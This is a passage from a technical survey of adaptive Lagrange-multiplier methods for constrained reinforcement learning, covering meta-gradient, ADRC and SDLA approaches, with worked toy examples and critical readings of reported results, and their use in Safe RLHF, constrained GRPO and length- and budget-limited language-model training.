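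Calian and colleagues tested MetaL on four simulated bodies with eight seeds, at several levels of difficulty and several limits, some of which were impossible to meet. They scored each method by its return minus 1,000 times its excess cost. MetaL scored 678, compared with 479 for the same algorithm with a constant dual step and 641 for the best of four fixed penalties.

MetaL scored higher than the constant dual step because its return was higher (921 against 648), even though its average excess was also higher (0.24 against 0.17). If the score weighted the excess by more than about 3,700, the constant dual step would score higher. In an example with a limit that was impossible to meet, the learned step size shrank to almost nothing and λ settled at a constant value. This prevents the runaway multiplier that Roy and colleagues saw, but only by no longer enforcing the limit. Calian and colleagues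 intend the method for constraints whose violation is undesirable but not catastrophic.

### Learning the limit itself

Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, use meta-gradients to change the cost limit d and SAC's entropy weight α, which controls how much the policy explores. With Q_R and Q_C for the critics' estimates of future reward and cost, the inner updates are:

λ′ = λ + η_λ (Q_C − d)

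θ′ = θ + η_θ ∇_θ [Q_R − λ′ Q_C − α log π]

The outer updates then evaluate the new policy on a fresh batch:

d′ = d + η_d ∇_d [λ′ Q_C − Q_R]

α′ = α + η_α ∇_α [Q_R − λ′ (Q_C − d′)]

The limit d affects the outer objective because raising it lowers λ′, which lets the policy take more risk. The program treats the λ′ inside the outer objective as a constant when differentiating with respect to d. The bracket in the update of d is the negative of the penalized reward, so the limit moves in the direction that makes the new policy perform worse. Honari and colleagues describe this as capturing the policy's worst-case performance.

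In the original toy problem, with cost x, the limit's update becomes:

d′ = d + η_d η_θ η_λ (λ′ + 2x′ − 6)

If the robot would still gain by speeding up at the current penalty, the bracket is negative and the limit tightens. If the robot would gain by slowing down, the limit loosens. Once the policy has settled, the bracket is zero and the limit stops moving, whatever its value. The system can therefore settle at a speed of 1 with a multiplier of 4 and a limit of 1, or at a speed of 2 with a multiplier of 2 and a limit of 2.

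The final limit therefore depends on how training started. Suppose the steps are small and the limit changes at the same rate as the robot's speed but in the opposite direction, so their sum stays constant. With λ0 = 4 and a starting limit of 1, a robot that begins at a standstill ends with a limit of 0.5. A robot that begins at speed 3 ends with a limit of 2, so the more dangerous starting policy gets the looser limit. A limit set by an outside safety requirement should not change this way.

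In the experiments, Q_C estimates the discounted probability of a failure, and an episode ends at the first violation. The limit starts at 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, λ can only fall until the limit tightens, provided the critic is accurate. The table compares Meta SAC-Lag with a SAC-Lagrangian baseline that uses a fixed limit and multiplier. Honari and colleagues tuned both values for each task. Each result gives the return, followed by the share of episodes with a violation.

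| Task | λ0 | Fixed limit | Baseline result | Meta SAC-Lag result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running below a speed limit | 10 | 0.4 | 956; 0.42 | 813; 0.49 |
| Mobile arm closing a drawer | 10 | 0.6 | 2.2; 0.69 | 63; 0.20 |
| Car driving in a circle | 100 | 0.5 | 11.7; 0.10 | 13.8; 0.31 |
| Arm pushing a box without toppling it | 1,000 | 0.5 | −6.6; 0.66 | 7.5; 0.004 |
| Hand rotating an egg | 100 | 0.5 | 129; 0.21 | 115; 0.11 |

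Meta SAC-Lag did better on both measures for the drawer and box tasks, and worse on both for the humanoid task. On the box task, another baseline with a fixed limit did almost as well, with a return of 7.6 and a violation rate of 0.007, so that task didn't require an adaptive limit. Honari and colleagues report no spreads and mention only "multiple independent runs", so it is hard to separate the method's effect from chance.

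In another experiment, a real robot arm was trained to pour coffee without collisions or spills. Its results were comparable to those of policies trained in simulation. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but without a fixed-limit baseline, it doesn't show whether learning the limit helped.

Meta SAC-Lag removes the need to choose a limit and an entropy weight, but it adds a learning rate for each. Honari and colleagues tried a second outer objective for the limit, which did worse, but they report no test of the two added rates. They also took λ0 from the tuned baseline, where it ranged from 10 to 1,000 across the five tasks, so the user still has to choose it.

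### Later work on the same problems

Neither 2024 method seems to have been independently replicated. Later papers mostly describe the same difficulties and propose other remedies. *Adaptive Shielding* reports that PPO-Lagrangian and a related method remain sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, which Chen and colleagues' rule does not adjust. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) warns that a large λ can destabilize the policy by forcing aggressive gradient steps, and proposes updating λ with an observer that estimates disturbances. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes finding λ by a numerical search, which needs no dual step size but adds a temperature, a regularization strength and a cap.

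Meta-gradients can also change λ directly, so there is no need to learn a step size or a limit first. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for agents that learn from demonstrations.

All of these meta-gradient methods depend on how many policy updates pass before the outer objective is evaluated. Meta SAC-Lag evaluates the limit after a single update, although a change in the limit may take hundreds of updates to have its full effect. Differentiating through a fully trained policy would capture that effect but usually requires second derivatives. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) identifies second derivatives as the reason such methods scale poorly, and derives an algorithm that avoids them by using the known form of the best policy under an entropy bonus.

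## Controllers and direct solvers that replace the dual step size

Stooke and colleagues expected control engineering to offer more than PID rules, including established tuning methods. PID multipliers are still hard to tune, particularly with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026), which proposes a method for handling several constraints, reports that only a narrow range of settings around K_I = 0.001 kept costs fairly steady near their limits. Two methods from 2026 do not use a dual step size. ADRC-Lagrangian computes λ with a different controller, and Structural Dual Adaptation solves for λ directly after each batch of data.

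### A moving limit and an estimate of the drift

In January 2026, Mingxu Zhang, Huicheng Zhang and colleagues introduced ADRC-Lagrangian in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) treats everything unknown about a system as one "disturbance", estimates it and cancels it.

The method first replaces the fixed cost limit d with a path r that starts at the current cost and approaches d smoothly. If the cost starts at c₀ and is neither rising nor falling, the path is:

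r(t) = d + (c₀ − d)(1 + c_r t) e^(−c_r t)

A larger c_r makes the path approach the limit faster. Suppose the cost starts at 75 and the limit is 25. With c_r = 0.1, the path is at 61.8 after 10 multiplier updates and 45.3 after 20. With c_r = 0.25, it is at 39.4 and 27.0 at the same points. The multiplier responds to the cost's distance from this path, so it doesn't have to remove the whole excess at once.

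The method then assumes that the multiplier acts on cost like a force on a mass:

c″ = f − λ

Here c is the cost and f is the disturbance, which covers everything else that changes the trend in cost, such as the policy's search for reward. The minus sign means that a larger λ pushes cost down, an assumption that *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) identifies as part of treating λ as a control input. An observer, a small running calculation, keeps an estimate f̂ that follows f:

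f̂′ = ω_o (f − f̂)

The program can't measure f, but it can compute the same estimate from the changes in cost and the λ it has applied. A larger ω_o makes the estimate follow f faster. According to *Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC) Toolbox for MATLAB/Simulink* (2021), the error caused by a changing disturbance shrinks in proportion to 1/ω_o.

With e = c − r for the distance from the path, the multiplier is:

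λ = k_ap e + k_ad e′ + f̂ − r″

If the estimate f̂ is exact, the distance e satisfies e″ + k_ad e′ + k_ap e = 0. This is again the equation for a weight on a spring, with k_ap as the stiffness and k_ad as the friction.

### The rule in PID form

Substituting the observer's formula into the rule for λ gives a PID rule with these gains:

K_P = k_ap + ω_o k_ad, K_I = ω_o k_ap, K_D = k_ad + ω_o

Zhong, Huang and Guo (2019), in *A Parameter Formula Connecting PID and ADRC*, derived this correspondence for controllers in general. ADRC-Lagrangian is therefore a PID rule that follows a moving limit and recomputes its gains during training. The product ω_o k_ap acts as the dual step size. With constant gains and no clipping, the distances from the path must still add up to λ*/(ω_o k_ap) before λ can hold the cost at the limit.

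The default gains, k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, give the spring equation very little friction. The cost would swing around its path with a period of about 20 updates, and the swings would take about 139 updates to halve. To prevent oscillation, k_ad would have to be at least 2√k_ap, or about 0.63. Real policies may oscillate less than this model predicts. In the toy problem, for example, λ acts on the cost's rate of change rather than its acceleration, and the curvature of the reward adds friction.

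In the same model, a PID rule under a constant disturbance is stable only if K_P K_D exceeds K_I. All positive ADRC gains meet that condition, but the PID baseline's gains (K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01) miss it by a factor of ten. The difference between the two methods' results may therefore be partly due to the choice of gains. Mingxu Zhang and colleagues also tested the baseline with K_D raised to 1. On CarPush, its violation rate (the share of training episodes over the limit) fell from 67 to 51 percent. On CarButton, the rate stayed near 100 percent and the average cost rose.

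### Estimating the observer gain during training

The user doesn't set ω_o. The program computes a lower bound for it, which comes from Zhong and colleagues. Suppose f changes by at most L₁ per unit of cost and by at most L₂ per unit of the cost's rate of change. The bound is:

ω_o > max{0, (L₁ − k_ap)/k_ad, L₂ − k_ad, ω̄}

The terms with L₁ and L₂ ensure that K_P exceeds L₁ and K_D exceeds L₂, so the controller's correction is stronger than the disturbance. The term ω̄ is the largest root of a fourth-degree polynomial and keeps the integral gain from being too large relative to the other two gains. Zhong and colleagues proved that any ω_o above the bound brings the system to its target. In their simulations, the bound was 6 and they set ω_o to 10.

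Nobody knows L₁ and L₂ for a training run, so the program estimates them from measured costs. For L₁ it uses:

L₁ ≈ max |c″(t+1) − c″(t)| / |c(t+1) − c(t)|

The automatic estimate spares the user a choice, but noise can greatly inflate this ratio and therefore the gain. For example, if four successive costs are 30, 34, 33 and 37, the second differences, which stand in for c″, are −5 and 5. These differ by 10, while the two middle costs differ by only 1, so L₁ is 10 and, with the default gains, ω_o has to exceed 990. The program smooths the derivative term by giving the newest value a weight of 5 percent, but a rise of 4 in cost could still add almost 200 to λ, which is capped at 100. If the maximum covers the whole run, one such coincidence affects all later updates.

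### Sweeps on RacecarGoal

Mingxu Zhang and colleagues tested the remaining settings mainly on RacecarGoal, where a fast, agile car drives to goals among hazards. They set the limit at 25 and used PPO and its predecessor TRPO, which restricts each policy update more strictly. The table gives violation rates in percent, in the order of the settings.

| Algorithm | Setting | ADRC-Lagrangian | PID | Ordinary dual update |
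|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | c_r = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 34, 33, 53, 49, 63 | 79 | 84 |
| TRPO | c_r = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 34, 29, 31, 41, 39 | 45 | 87 |
| PPO | k_ap = 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 20, 33, 70 | 79 | 84 |
| TRPO | k_ad = 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 39, 38, 29 | 45 | 87 |

Every setting in the table beat both baselines, and Mingxu Zhang and colleagues describe the method as robust on that basis, but the choice of setting still matters. With PPO, raising c_r from 0.1 to 0.25 almost doubled the violation rate. Changing k_ap moved the rate by 50 points, more than the 46-point difference between the default setting and PID. A user who chose k_ap = 1 would get little of the improvement.

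On CarPush, some settings had higher violation rates than both baselines. PPO with k_ap = 1 had a rate of 86 percent, compared with 67 percent for PID and 46 percent for the ordinary update. TRPO with c_r = 0.05 had a rate of 46 percent, compared with 38 percent for PID and 44 percent for the ordinary update.

The sweep results include no measure of spread, and an appendix table gives different violation rates for two of the k_ap settings. In the main comparison on RacecarGoal with PPO, the violation rate over five seeds was 47 ± 22 percent for ADRC-Lagrangian and 72 ± 25 percent for PID. Gaps of 10 or 20 points between settings could therefore be chance, but a 50-point range is less likely to be. The direction of the k_ap result also agrees with the spring equation, since the small friction has less to damp when stiffness is lower. The k_ad results are mixed. Raising k_ad to 1 helped TRPO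 on RacecarGoal, but with PPO it increased the violation rate from 33 to 49 percent.

Mingxu Zhang and colleagues show the returns in these sweeps only as learning curves, so it is hard to judge how much return the safer settings lost. At k_ap = 0.01, the average cost was 15, well below the limit, so the agent may have become too cautious. Their numerical results for return are mixed. On the hopper with TRPO, ADRC-Lagrangian cut violations from 39 to 1 percent, but the average return during training fell from 1,448 to 1,081. On the swimmer, violations fell from 35 to 11 percent and the return rose from 27.7 to 35.7. At the highest level of injected noise, the swimmer's return dropped to 12.4.

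In an ablation on RacecarGoal with PPO, the full method had a violation rate of 33 percent, compared with 79 percent for the PID baseline. Using the moving path with the baseline's gains, or the adaptive gains with a fixed limit, gave rates between 54 and 65 percent, which suggests that both parts contribute.

### Why an exact solution for λ jumps

Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA) has no controller. Yu, Song and colleagues presented it in November 2026, in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from the fact that the dual problem has an easy exact solution once the policy is fixed. The reward no longer depends on λ, so the program only has to minimize:

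λ(d − c), for λ between 0 and λ_max

This is a straight line in λ, so its lowest point is at one end of the allowed range. With a limit of 25 and a cap of 10, the best λ is 0 when the cost is 24.9 and 10 when the cost is 25.1. More accurate cost measurements would not remove this jump. An entropy bonus for exploration doesn't help either, because it is constant while the policy is fixed. The ordinary dual update avoids the jump only because its step size limits how far λ moves, so a method without a step size has to change the function it minimizes.

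### A surrogate with one minimum

Yu and colleagues replace the line with a curve. Let R and C be the total discounted reward and cost of one episode. The curve is:

g(λ) = τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

E is the average over the episodes in the batch, c is their average cost, and τ and β are settings. The squared term makes the curve bend upward, so it has exactly one minimum. Unless λ is at 0 or the cap, setting the slope to zero gives:

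λ = β (c + m(λ) − d)

Here m(λ) is a second average of the cost that weights each episode by e^((R − λC)/τ). Episodes with a high reward after the penalty count most, so m mainly reflects the cost of the most successful behavior. Because cost enters twice, the penalty starts early. If all episodes have the same cost, λ becomes positive once that cost exceeds half the limit.

The program finds the minimum by ternary search. It evaluates the curve at one third and two thirds of the interval from 0 to λ_max, discards the outer third next to the higher value, and repeats on the rest. After 15 rounds, an interval of length 10 has shrunk to 0.023. The search reuses the same batch of episodes, and SDLA took only about 1.5 percent more computing time than PPO-Lagrangian on the ant task.

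### How β changes the final cost

In the original toy problem, with cost x, all episodes are alike and m equals c. With the limit of 1, SDLA sets λ = β(2x − 1), and a settled policy drives at x = 3 − λ/2. Together these give:

x = (3 + β/2) / (1 + β)

The robot ends at a speed of 2.77 for β = 0.1, 1.75 for β = 1, exactly 1 for β = 4 and 0.73 for β = 10. As β grows further, the speed approaches 0.5, half the limit of 1. An ordinary dual update that converges reaches the limit whatever its step size, because it accumulates the excess speed and stops changing only when the excess is zero. SDLA doesn't accumulate the excess, so β affects the final policy as well as the course of training.

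Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the constrained optimum if β = λ*/m, with m measured at that optimum. In the toy problem this value is 4/1 = 4. Setting β exactly would require knowing λ* in advance. For other values of β, they bound the constraint violation and the lost reward. A larger β tightens the bound on the violation but loosens the bound on the lost reward, which is βC̄²/4, where C̄ is the largest possible discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound on lost reward is 250 points of discounted reward at β = 0.1, which is too loose to help choose β.

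The proof of convergence also requires the product of two rates to be below 1: how far the policy moves per unit change in λ, and how far λ moves per unit change in the policy. Disturbances then shrink from round to round and the updates converge. The proof applies to policies with a separate probability for every state and action, trained with an entropy bonus.

In the toy problem the product is ½ × 2β = β, so β has to be below 1 if the policy settles between updates. At β = 4, the value that puts the robot at the limit, the updates cycle. When λ is 0, the robot drives at 3, so the formula gives 20, which the cap reduces to 10. The robot then stops, the formula turns negative, and λ returns to 0. The surrogate was meant to remove this jump. If the policy instead takes one gradient step per update, using the λ from the previous batch as SDLA does, the cycle dies out for policy step sizes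 below 1/(2β), or 0.125 here. So the user still has to choose a policy step size that suits β, even though there is no dual step size to choose.

### Results and ablations

SDLA was tested on five velocity tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds. On four of them, its PPO version had the highest return of the PPO-based methods that stayed within the limit. On the ant, it had almost the same return as PPO-Lagrangian (3,200 against 3,206). Its clearest gain over PPO-Lagrangian was on the hopper, with 1,682 ± 47 against 962 ± 753. The SAC version had a higher return than SAC-Lagrangian on all five tasks and stayed within the limit on average, while SAC-Lagrangian exceeded it on three.

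SDLA also reduced violations during training, from 39 to 7 percent of updates on the ant and from 42 to 13 percent on the walker. Its multiplier moved at least ten times as far per update as PPO-Lagrangian's. Large movements in λ are therefore not harmful in themselves, at least when they follow the current cost.

An early penalty alone does not explain the reduction. Yu and colleagues tested a version that dropped the average cost c from the formula and used half the limit instead, with β doubled so that the penalty would start at the same cost and rise equally fast. This version exceeded the limit in 25 percent of updates on the ant and 74 percent on the swimmer, compared with 7 and 27 percent for SDLA.

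They varied β only on the ant task:

| β | Return | Cost | Average change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,200 ± 76 | 19.7 ± 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 3,132 ± 115 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 3,089 ± 97 | 15.3 ± 3.3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3,095 ± 130 | 10.5 ± 4.6 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3,108 ± 51 | 11.7 ± 5.4 | 0.76 |
| No squared term | 3,086 ± 93 | 12.3 ± 5.2 | 0.80 |

At high β the cost ends near 12.5, half the limit, as the formula predicts. The return hardly changes, because the ant loses little reward by behaving more safely. The sweep doesn't include values below the default of 0.1, where the toy problem predicts violations.

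The test of τ is even less demanding. At values of 1, 1.5 and 2, the cost stayed near 20 and the return stayed between 3,099 and 3,200. If two episodes differ by 5 points after the penalty, the better one gets 148 times the weight of the other at τ = 1 and 12 times at τ = 2. On a task with returns around 3,000, one episode probably dominates m at all three values.

HASARD, the other benchmark, gives the agent only first-person camera images. It has six tasks at three levels of difficulty, with cost limits of 5 or 50. SDLA was the only method whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and in each setting it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. It also had a higher average return than human players in six settings.

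Yu and colleagues took the baseline results from archived runs, usually three per setting, instead of rerunning the baselines. On the first level of Armament Burden, SDLA earned 19.5, the best constrained baseline 9.0, and PPO without any constraint 9.7. Since PPO was free to use any policy, better enforcement of the limit can't explain why SDLA earned twice as much. The penalty may have steered exploration in a useful direction, or the new runs may have differed from the archived ones in some other way.

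### Units and defaults of the new settings

Both methods replace the dual step size with other parameters, which helps users only if those are easier to set. The setting c_r has a direct meaning, since the path closes half of its initial gap to the limit after about 1.7/c_r updates. A user who wants this to take 17 updates can set c_r to 0.1. Belouadah and colleagues similarly defined CSPO's α as the fraction of the excess to remove. Users still can't determine the best value from a parameter's meaning alone, as the c_r sweep shows.

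Control engineers also set the other ADRC gains by choosing one speed ω for the whole loop, with k_ap = ω² and k_ad = 2ω. *Transfer Function Analysis and Implementation of Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2020) gives 3 to 10 times the loop's speed as the typical range for the observer. For k_ap = 0.1, k_ad is then 0.63 and ω_o is between about 1 and 3. The default k_ad and a noisy estimate of L₁ can produce values far from these.

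This recipe relies on knowing how strongly the control input acts on the system, which *Half-Gain Tuning for Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2020) calls the plant gain, b₀. Standard ADRC compensates for b₀, but ADRC-Lagrangian in effect fixes it at 1 for every task, so the gains don't adjust to the scale of the reward. Still, one set of gains gave PPO a lower average violation rate than both baselines on all 12 combinations of three robots and four tasks, although 81 percent of training episodes on RacecarButton still exceeded the limit.

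Larger rewards also require larger values of SDLA's τ and β, because τ is in units of reward and β converts excess cost into a penalty weight. Even so, Yu and colleagues used τ = 1, β = 0.1 and a cap of 10 on λ in all their main experiments, which covered five velocity tasks and 18 HASARD settings. This is better evidence for a default that works across tasks than most methods in this literature have. The cap rarely mattered on the velocity tasks, where λ came near it only on the swimmer, in 2.4 percent of updates.

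The defaults often left much of the cost limit unused. On the hardest level of Armament Burden, SDLA ended with a cost of 2.9 against a limit of 50 and a return of 2.9, while human players earned 9.0 at a cost of 31. Staying far below the limit sacrifices little return on the ant but could sacrifice much more on tasks such as Goal, where return fell steeply as cost fell in Spoor and colleagues' runs. Yu and colleagues did not test SDLA on the Safety Gym navigation tasks. A user who sees the cost settle far below the limit can lower β and train again, but that means searching over a penalty setting again.

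## Learned penalties in language model training

In language model training, the policy is the language model, an episode is one answer to a prompt, and reward and cost often come from other neural networks instead of a simulator. The usual unconstrained method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the reward model's scores for the language model's answers.

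*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model and a multiplier. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, with PPO-Lagrangian in three rounds, using new data and new reward and cost models each time. On their test prompts, the share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 percent.

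With c̄ for a moving average of the cost scores and d for the limit, the multiplier update is:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (c̄ − d)

This is the exponential form with plain gradient steps, which speeds up as λ grows. The second round used λ0 = 0.5, α = 0.04 and a limit of −3. If the excess stayed at 5, λ would reach 1.1 after six updates, 4.9 after ten and about 167 after twelve. The first and third rounds started at λ0 = 1. The first also used a smaller α of 0.01 and a limit of 0.

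The policy update uses the usual division by 1 + λ. RLHF also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. Dai and colleagues subtract half of this penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. The combined objective then multiplies the penalty by 1 + λ, and the division cancels this factor, so the penalty has the same weight at every λ.

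GPT-4 judged answers from models trained with the learned multiplier and with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the learned multiplier. This is only moderate evidence for learning the multiplier, since no weights between 2 and 5 were tested. The formula for the fixed-weight reward also lacks the division by 1 + λ. If the code follows this formula, a weight of 100 both penalizes harm heavily and greatly weakens the pull toward the starting model.

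### What a cost of zero means

Safety Gym's cost counts unsafe steps, but a learned cost has no such unit. The cost model learns from comparisons through the formula:

P(annotators judge answer 1 more harmful than answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C₁ − C₂)))

The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores C₁ and C₂. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises an average cost from −3 to 2, which is above a limit of zero. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine where zero should be.

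Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to set the zero point of the cost model's scores. An extra term in the model's loss pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so a score of 0 means the two labels are equally likely and a score of −3 means about a 5 percent chance of harm. Zero has this meaning for a single answer, but the constraint applies to the average score. If 60 percent of answers score 1 and the rest score −3, the average is −0.6, which meets a limit of zero although most answers are on the harmful side. If 10 percent score 20 and the rest score −2, the average is 0.2, which exceeds the limit.

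The scale also depends on how the cost model was trained. More consistent annotators produce larger differences between scores, and regularization shrinks those differences. Dai and colleagues used regularization in the second and third rounds but not in the first. Their cost models classified about 96 percent of test answers correctly in the first round and about 85 percent in the later ones. A limit of −3 therefore does not set exactly the same standard in different rounds.

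Later methods kept parts of this setup. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that also process images. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, consider Safe RLHF complex and unstable. They fine-tune the model first for reward and then for safety, which avoids the dual update but requires the user to choose λ. They also note that a model that refuses risky requests provides the strictly safe policy that the Slater condition requires. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that the stepwise method requires knowing λ* in advance, and return to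 updating λ during training. They set the limit to zero "for simplicity".

### Normalizing within a group of answers

Many language models now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a cost and a multiplier, the program can normalize at two points. Let σ_R, σ_C and σ_S be the group's standard deviations of reward, cost and the combined score S = R − λC, and let bars denote group means. Combining first gives:

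A = [(R − R̄) − λ(C − C̄)] / σ_S

Normalizing reward and cost separately gives:

A = (R − R̄)/σ_R − λ(C − C̄)/σ_C = (1/σ_R) [(R − R̄) − λ(σ_R/σ_C)(C − C̄)]

The first version keeps the weight of cost relative to reward at λ, while the second changes this effective multiplier to λσ_R/σ_C. Suppose λ is 2 and a group has four answers, with rewards of 0 or 10 and costs of 0 or 1. Then σ_R is 5, σ_C is 0.5 and σ_S is 5.1.

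| Answer | Reward | Cost | Advantage, combined first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmful | 10 | 1 | 0.78 | −1 |
| Helpful, harmless | 10 | 0 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Unhelpful, harmful | 0 | 1 | −1.18 | −3 |
| Unhelpful, harmless | 0 | 0 | −0.78 | 1 |

Separate normalization raises the effective multiplier from 2 to 20, which reverses the order of the first and last answers. It also removes the units of the reward and cost models, much as normalization did in the section on reward scale. However, the effective multiplier then varies between prompts. If the cost is 0 or 1 and there are 16 answers, a violation counts about twice as much when one answer violates the constraint as when eight do.

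Combining the reward and cost before normalizing has a different problem when all the answers in a group have the same reward. The combined scores then differ only by λ times the cost, and dividing by σ_S cancels λ. For example, suppose four answers all fail, one of them has a cost of 1, and λ is 0.01. The costly answer gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if λ were 100. With separate normalization it gets −0.017. Similarly, when all the answers have the same cost, the reward gets full strength however small its weight is.

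### Experiments with constrained GRPO

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders using the normalized multipliers of Roy and colleagues. They argue for separate normalization because a shared denominator makes the update respond to λ in unintended ways, but they acknowledge that separate normalization does not preserve the original Lagrangian exactly.

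The first test was a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The test used five seeds and set both limits at 1 percent. When reward and cost were normalized separately, violations settled near the limits and training was more stable. When they were combined first, violations fell almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small. With fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated lava steps. The cancellation of λ probably explains much of this. The agent earns reward only at the goal, so many groups must have had equal rewards.

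The second test was NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned trajectories with a 1 percent limit each on collisions, departures from the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. With the combined-first version, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model kept improving its progress along the route and never met that limit in training. This could have happened because progress, despite its small weight, would count in full in groups where every trajectory stayed on the road.

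On the benchmark's real scenes, separate normalization had the highest overall score at 0.774, compared with 0.743 for combining first and 0.737 for PPO-Lagrangian. On synthetic scenes where the car had to recover from a bad position, PPO-Lagrangian scored highest at 0.536, compared with 0.516 and 0.436 for the two GRPO versions. Even with separate normalization, 93 percent of trajectories on the real scenes stayed in the drivable area, below the 99 percent target.

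The third test used grade-school math problems. The reward favored short answers, and correctness was a constraint.

| Model size | Required correctness | PPO-Lagrangian | Combined first | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

At 7 billion parameters, combining before normalizing made answers much less correct and cut their average length to 120 tokens, compared with 257 for separate normalization (a token is a word or part of one). Every method met the requirements on the training problems, but none met the correctness requirement on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues chose a different requirement for each model size because one that is too high may be impossible to meet. The driving and math results have no measure of spread, but the two GRPO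 versions rank the same way in all three tests.

### A limit on answer length

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, limited the average length of answers to math problems, so their cost has a clear unit. With L̄ for the average length and B for the token budget, the update is:

λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1), clipped to between 0 and Λ

They combine reward and cost before normalizing. When they used L/B − 1 as the cost of each answer, the model drifted toward extremely short answers, which they attribute to the constant incentive to shorten whenever λ is above zero. Group normalization probably makes this worse, because the penalty has its full effect at any positive λ when all the answers are correct or all are wrong. To remedy this, they set the cost to zero for answers within the budget.

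The cap on λ is Λ = B/(L_max − B), where B is the token budget and L_max is the maximum answer length. For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the cap keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. However, the cap may be lower than the λ needed to meet the budget.

On four math benchmarks, the method reduced the average answer length of one 1.5-billion-parameter model from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while accuracy fell from 51.1 to 50.3 percent. A second model, trained with a budget of 1,500 tokens, averaged 2,914 when tested, almost twice its budget. The tests allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens and used different problems from training, so a model that meets its budget in training can still exceed it in testing.

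*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) adjusts a length budget directly for each question. Larger steps shortened answers faster but slightly reduced accuracy.

### One multiplier per budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters as multi-turn agents whose budgets can differ between tasks. In AppWorld, the main environment, agents complete everyday digital tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. The budget limits steps, tool calls or tokens, and the agent sees its total and remaining budget at every turn.

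Two of their reward rules, called Rate and Dual, use a separate multiplier λ_b for each of six training budgets. A single constraint on the overall rate of overspending would let an agent overspend in 30 percent of tasks at the tightest budget and still average 5 percent if it never overspent at the other five. With p̂_b for the share of attempts at budget b that overspend, the update is:

λ_b ← λ_b + β(p̂_b − 0.05)

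The result stays between zero and a cap. The penalty for overspending is 6λ_b, because each budget comes up in one sixth of the tasks. Rate subtracts only this penalty, up to a maximum of 1. Dual caps it at 0.5 and adds a second penalty of up to 0.5, which follows a fixed rule and grows with the amount overspent. As in LACONIC, the caps ensure that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that overspending can stay above 5 percent once the penalty reaches its cap.

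The step size β was 0.01 for the larger model and 0.04 for the smaller one. The table shows the fastest possible changes in Dual's learned penalty, counting only updates in which the budget appears.

| Model size | Change in penalty per unit of excess rate | Updates from 0 to 0.5 | Updates from 0.5 to 0 | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 0.06 | 9 | 167 | 120 |
| 4 billion | 0.24 | 3 | 42 | 80 |

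The penalty can rise about 19 times as fast as it can fall, because the rate of overspending can be 95 percentage points above the target but only 5 below it. If the penalty reaches the cap early in the larger model's run, it can't return to zero before training ends, so it may act much like a fixed penalty. Lamb and colleagues report no sweep of β, the target rate or the caps.

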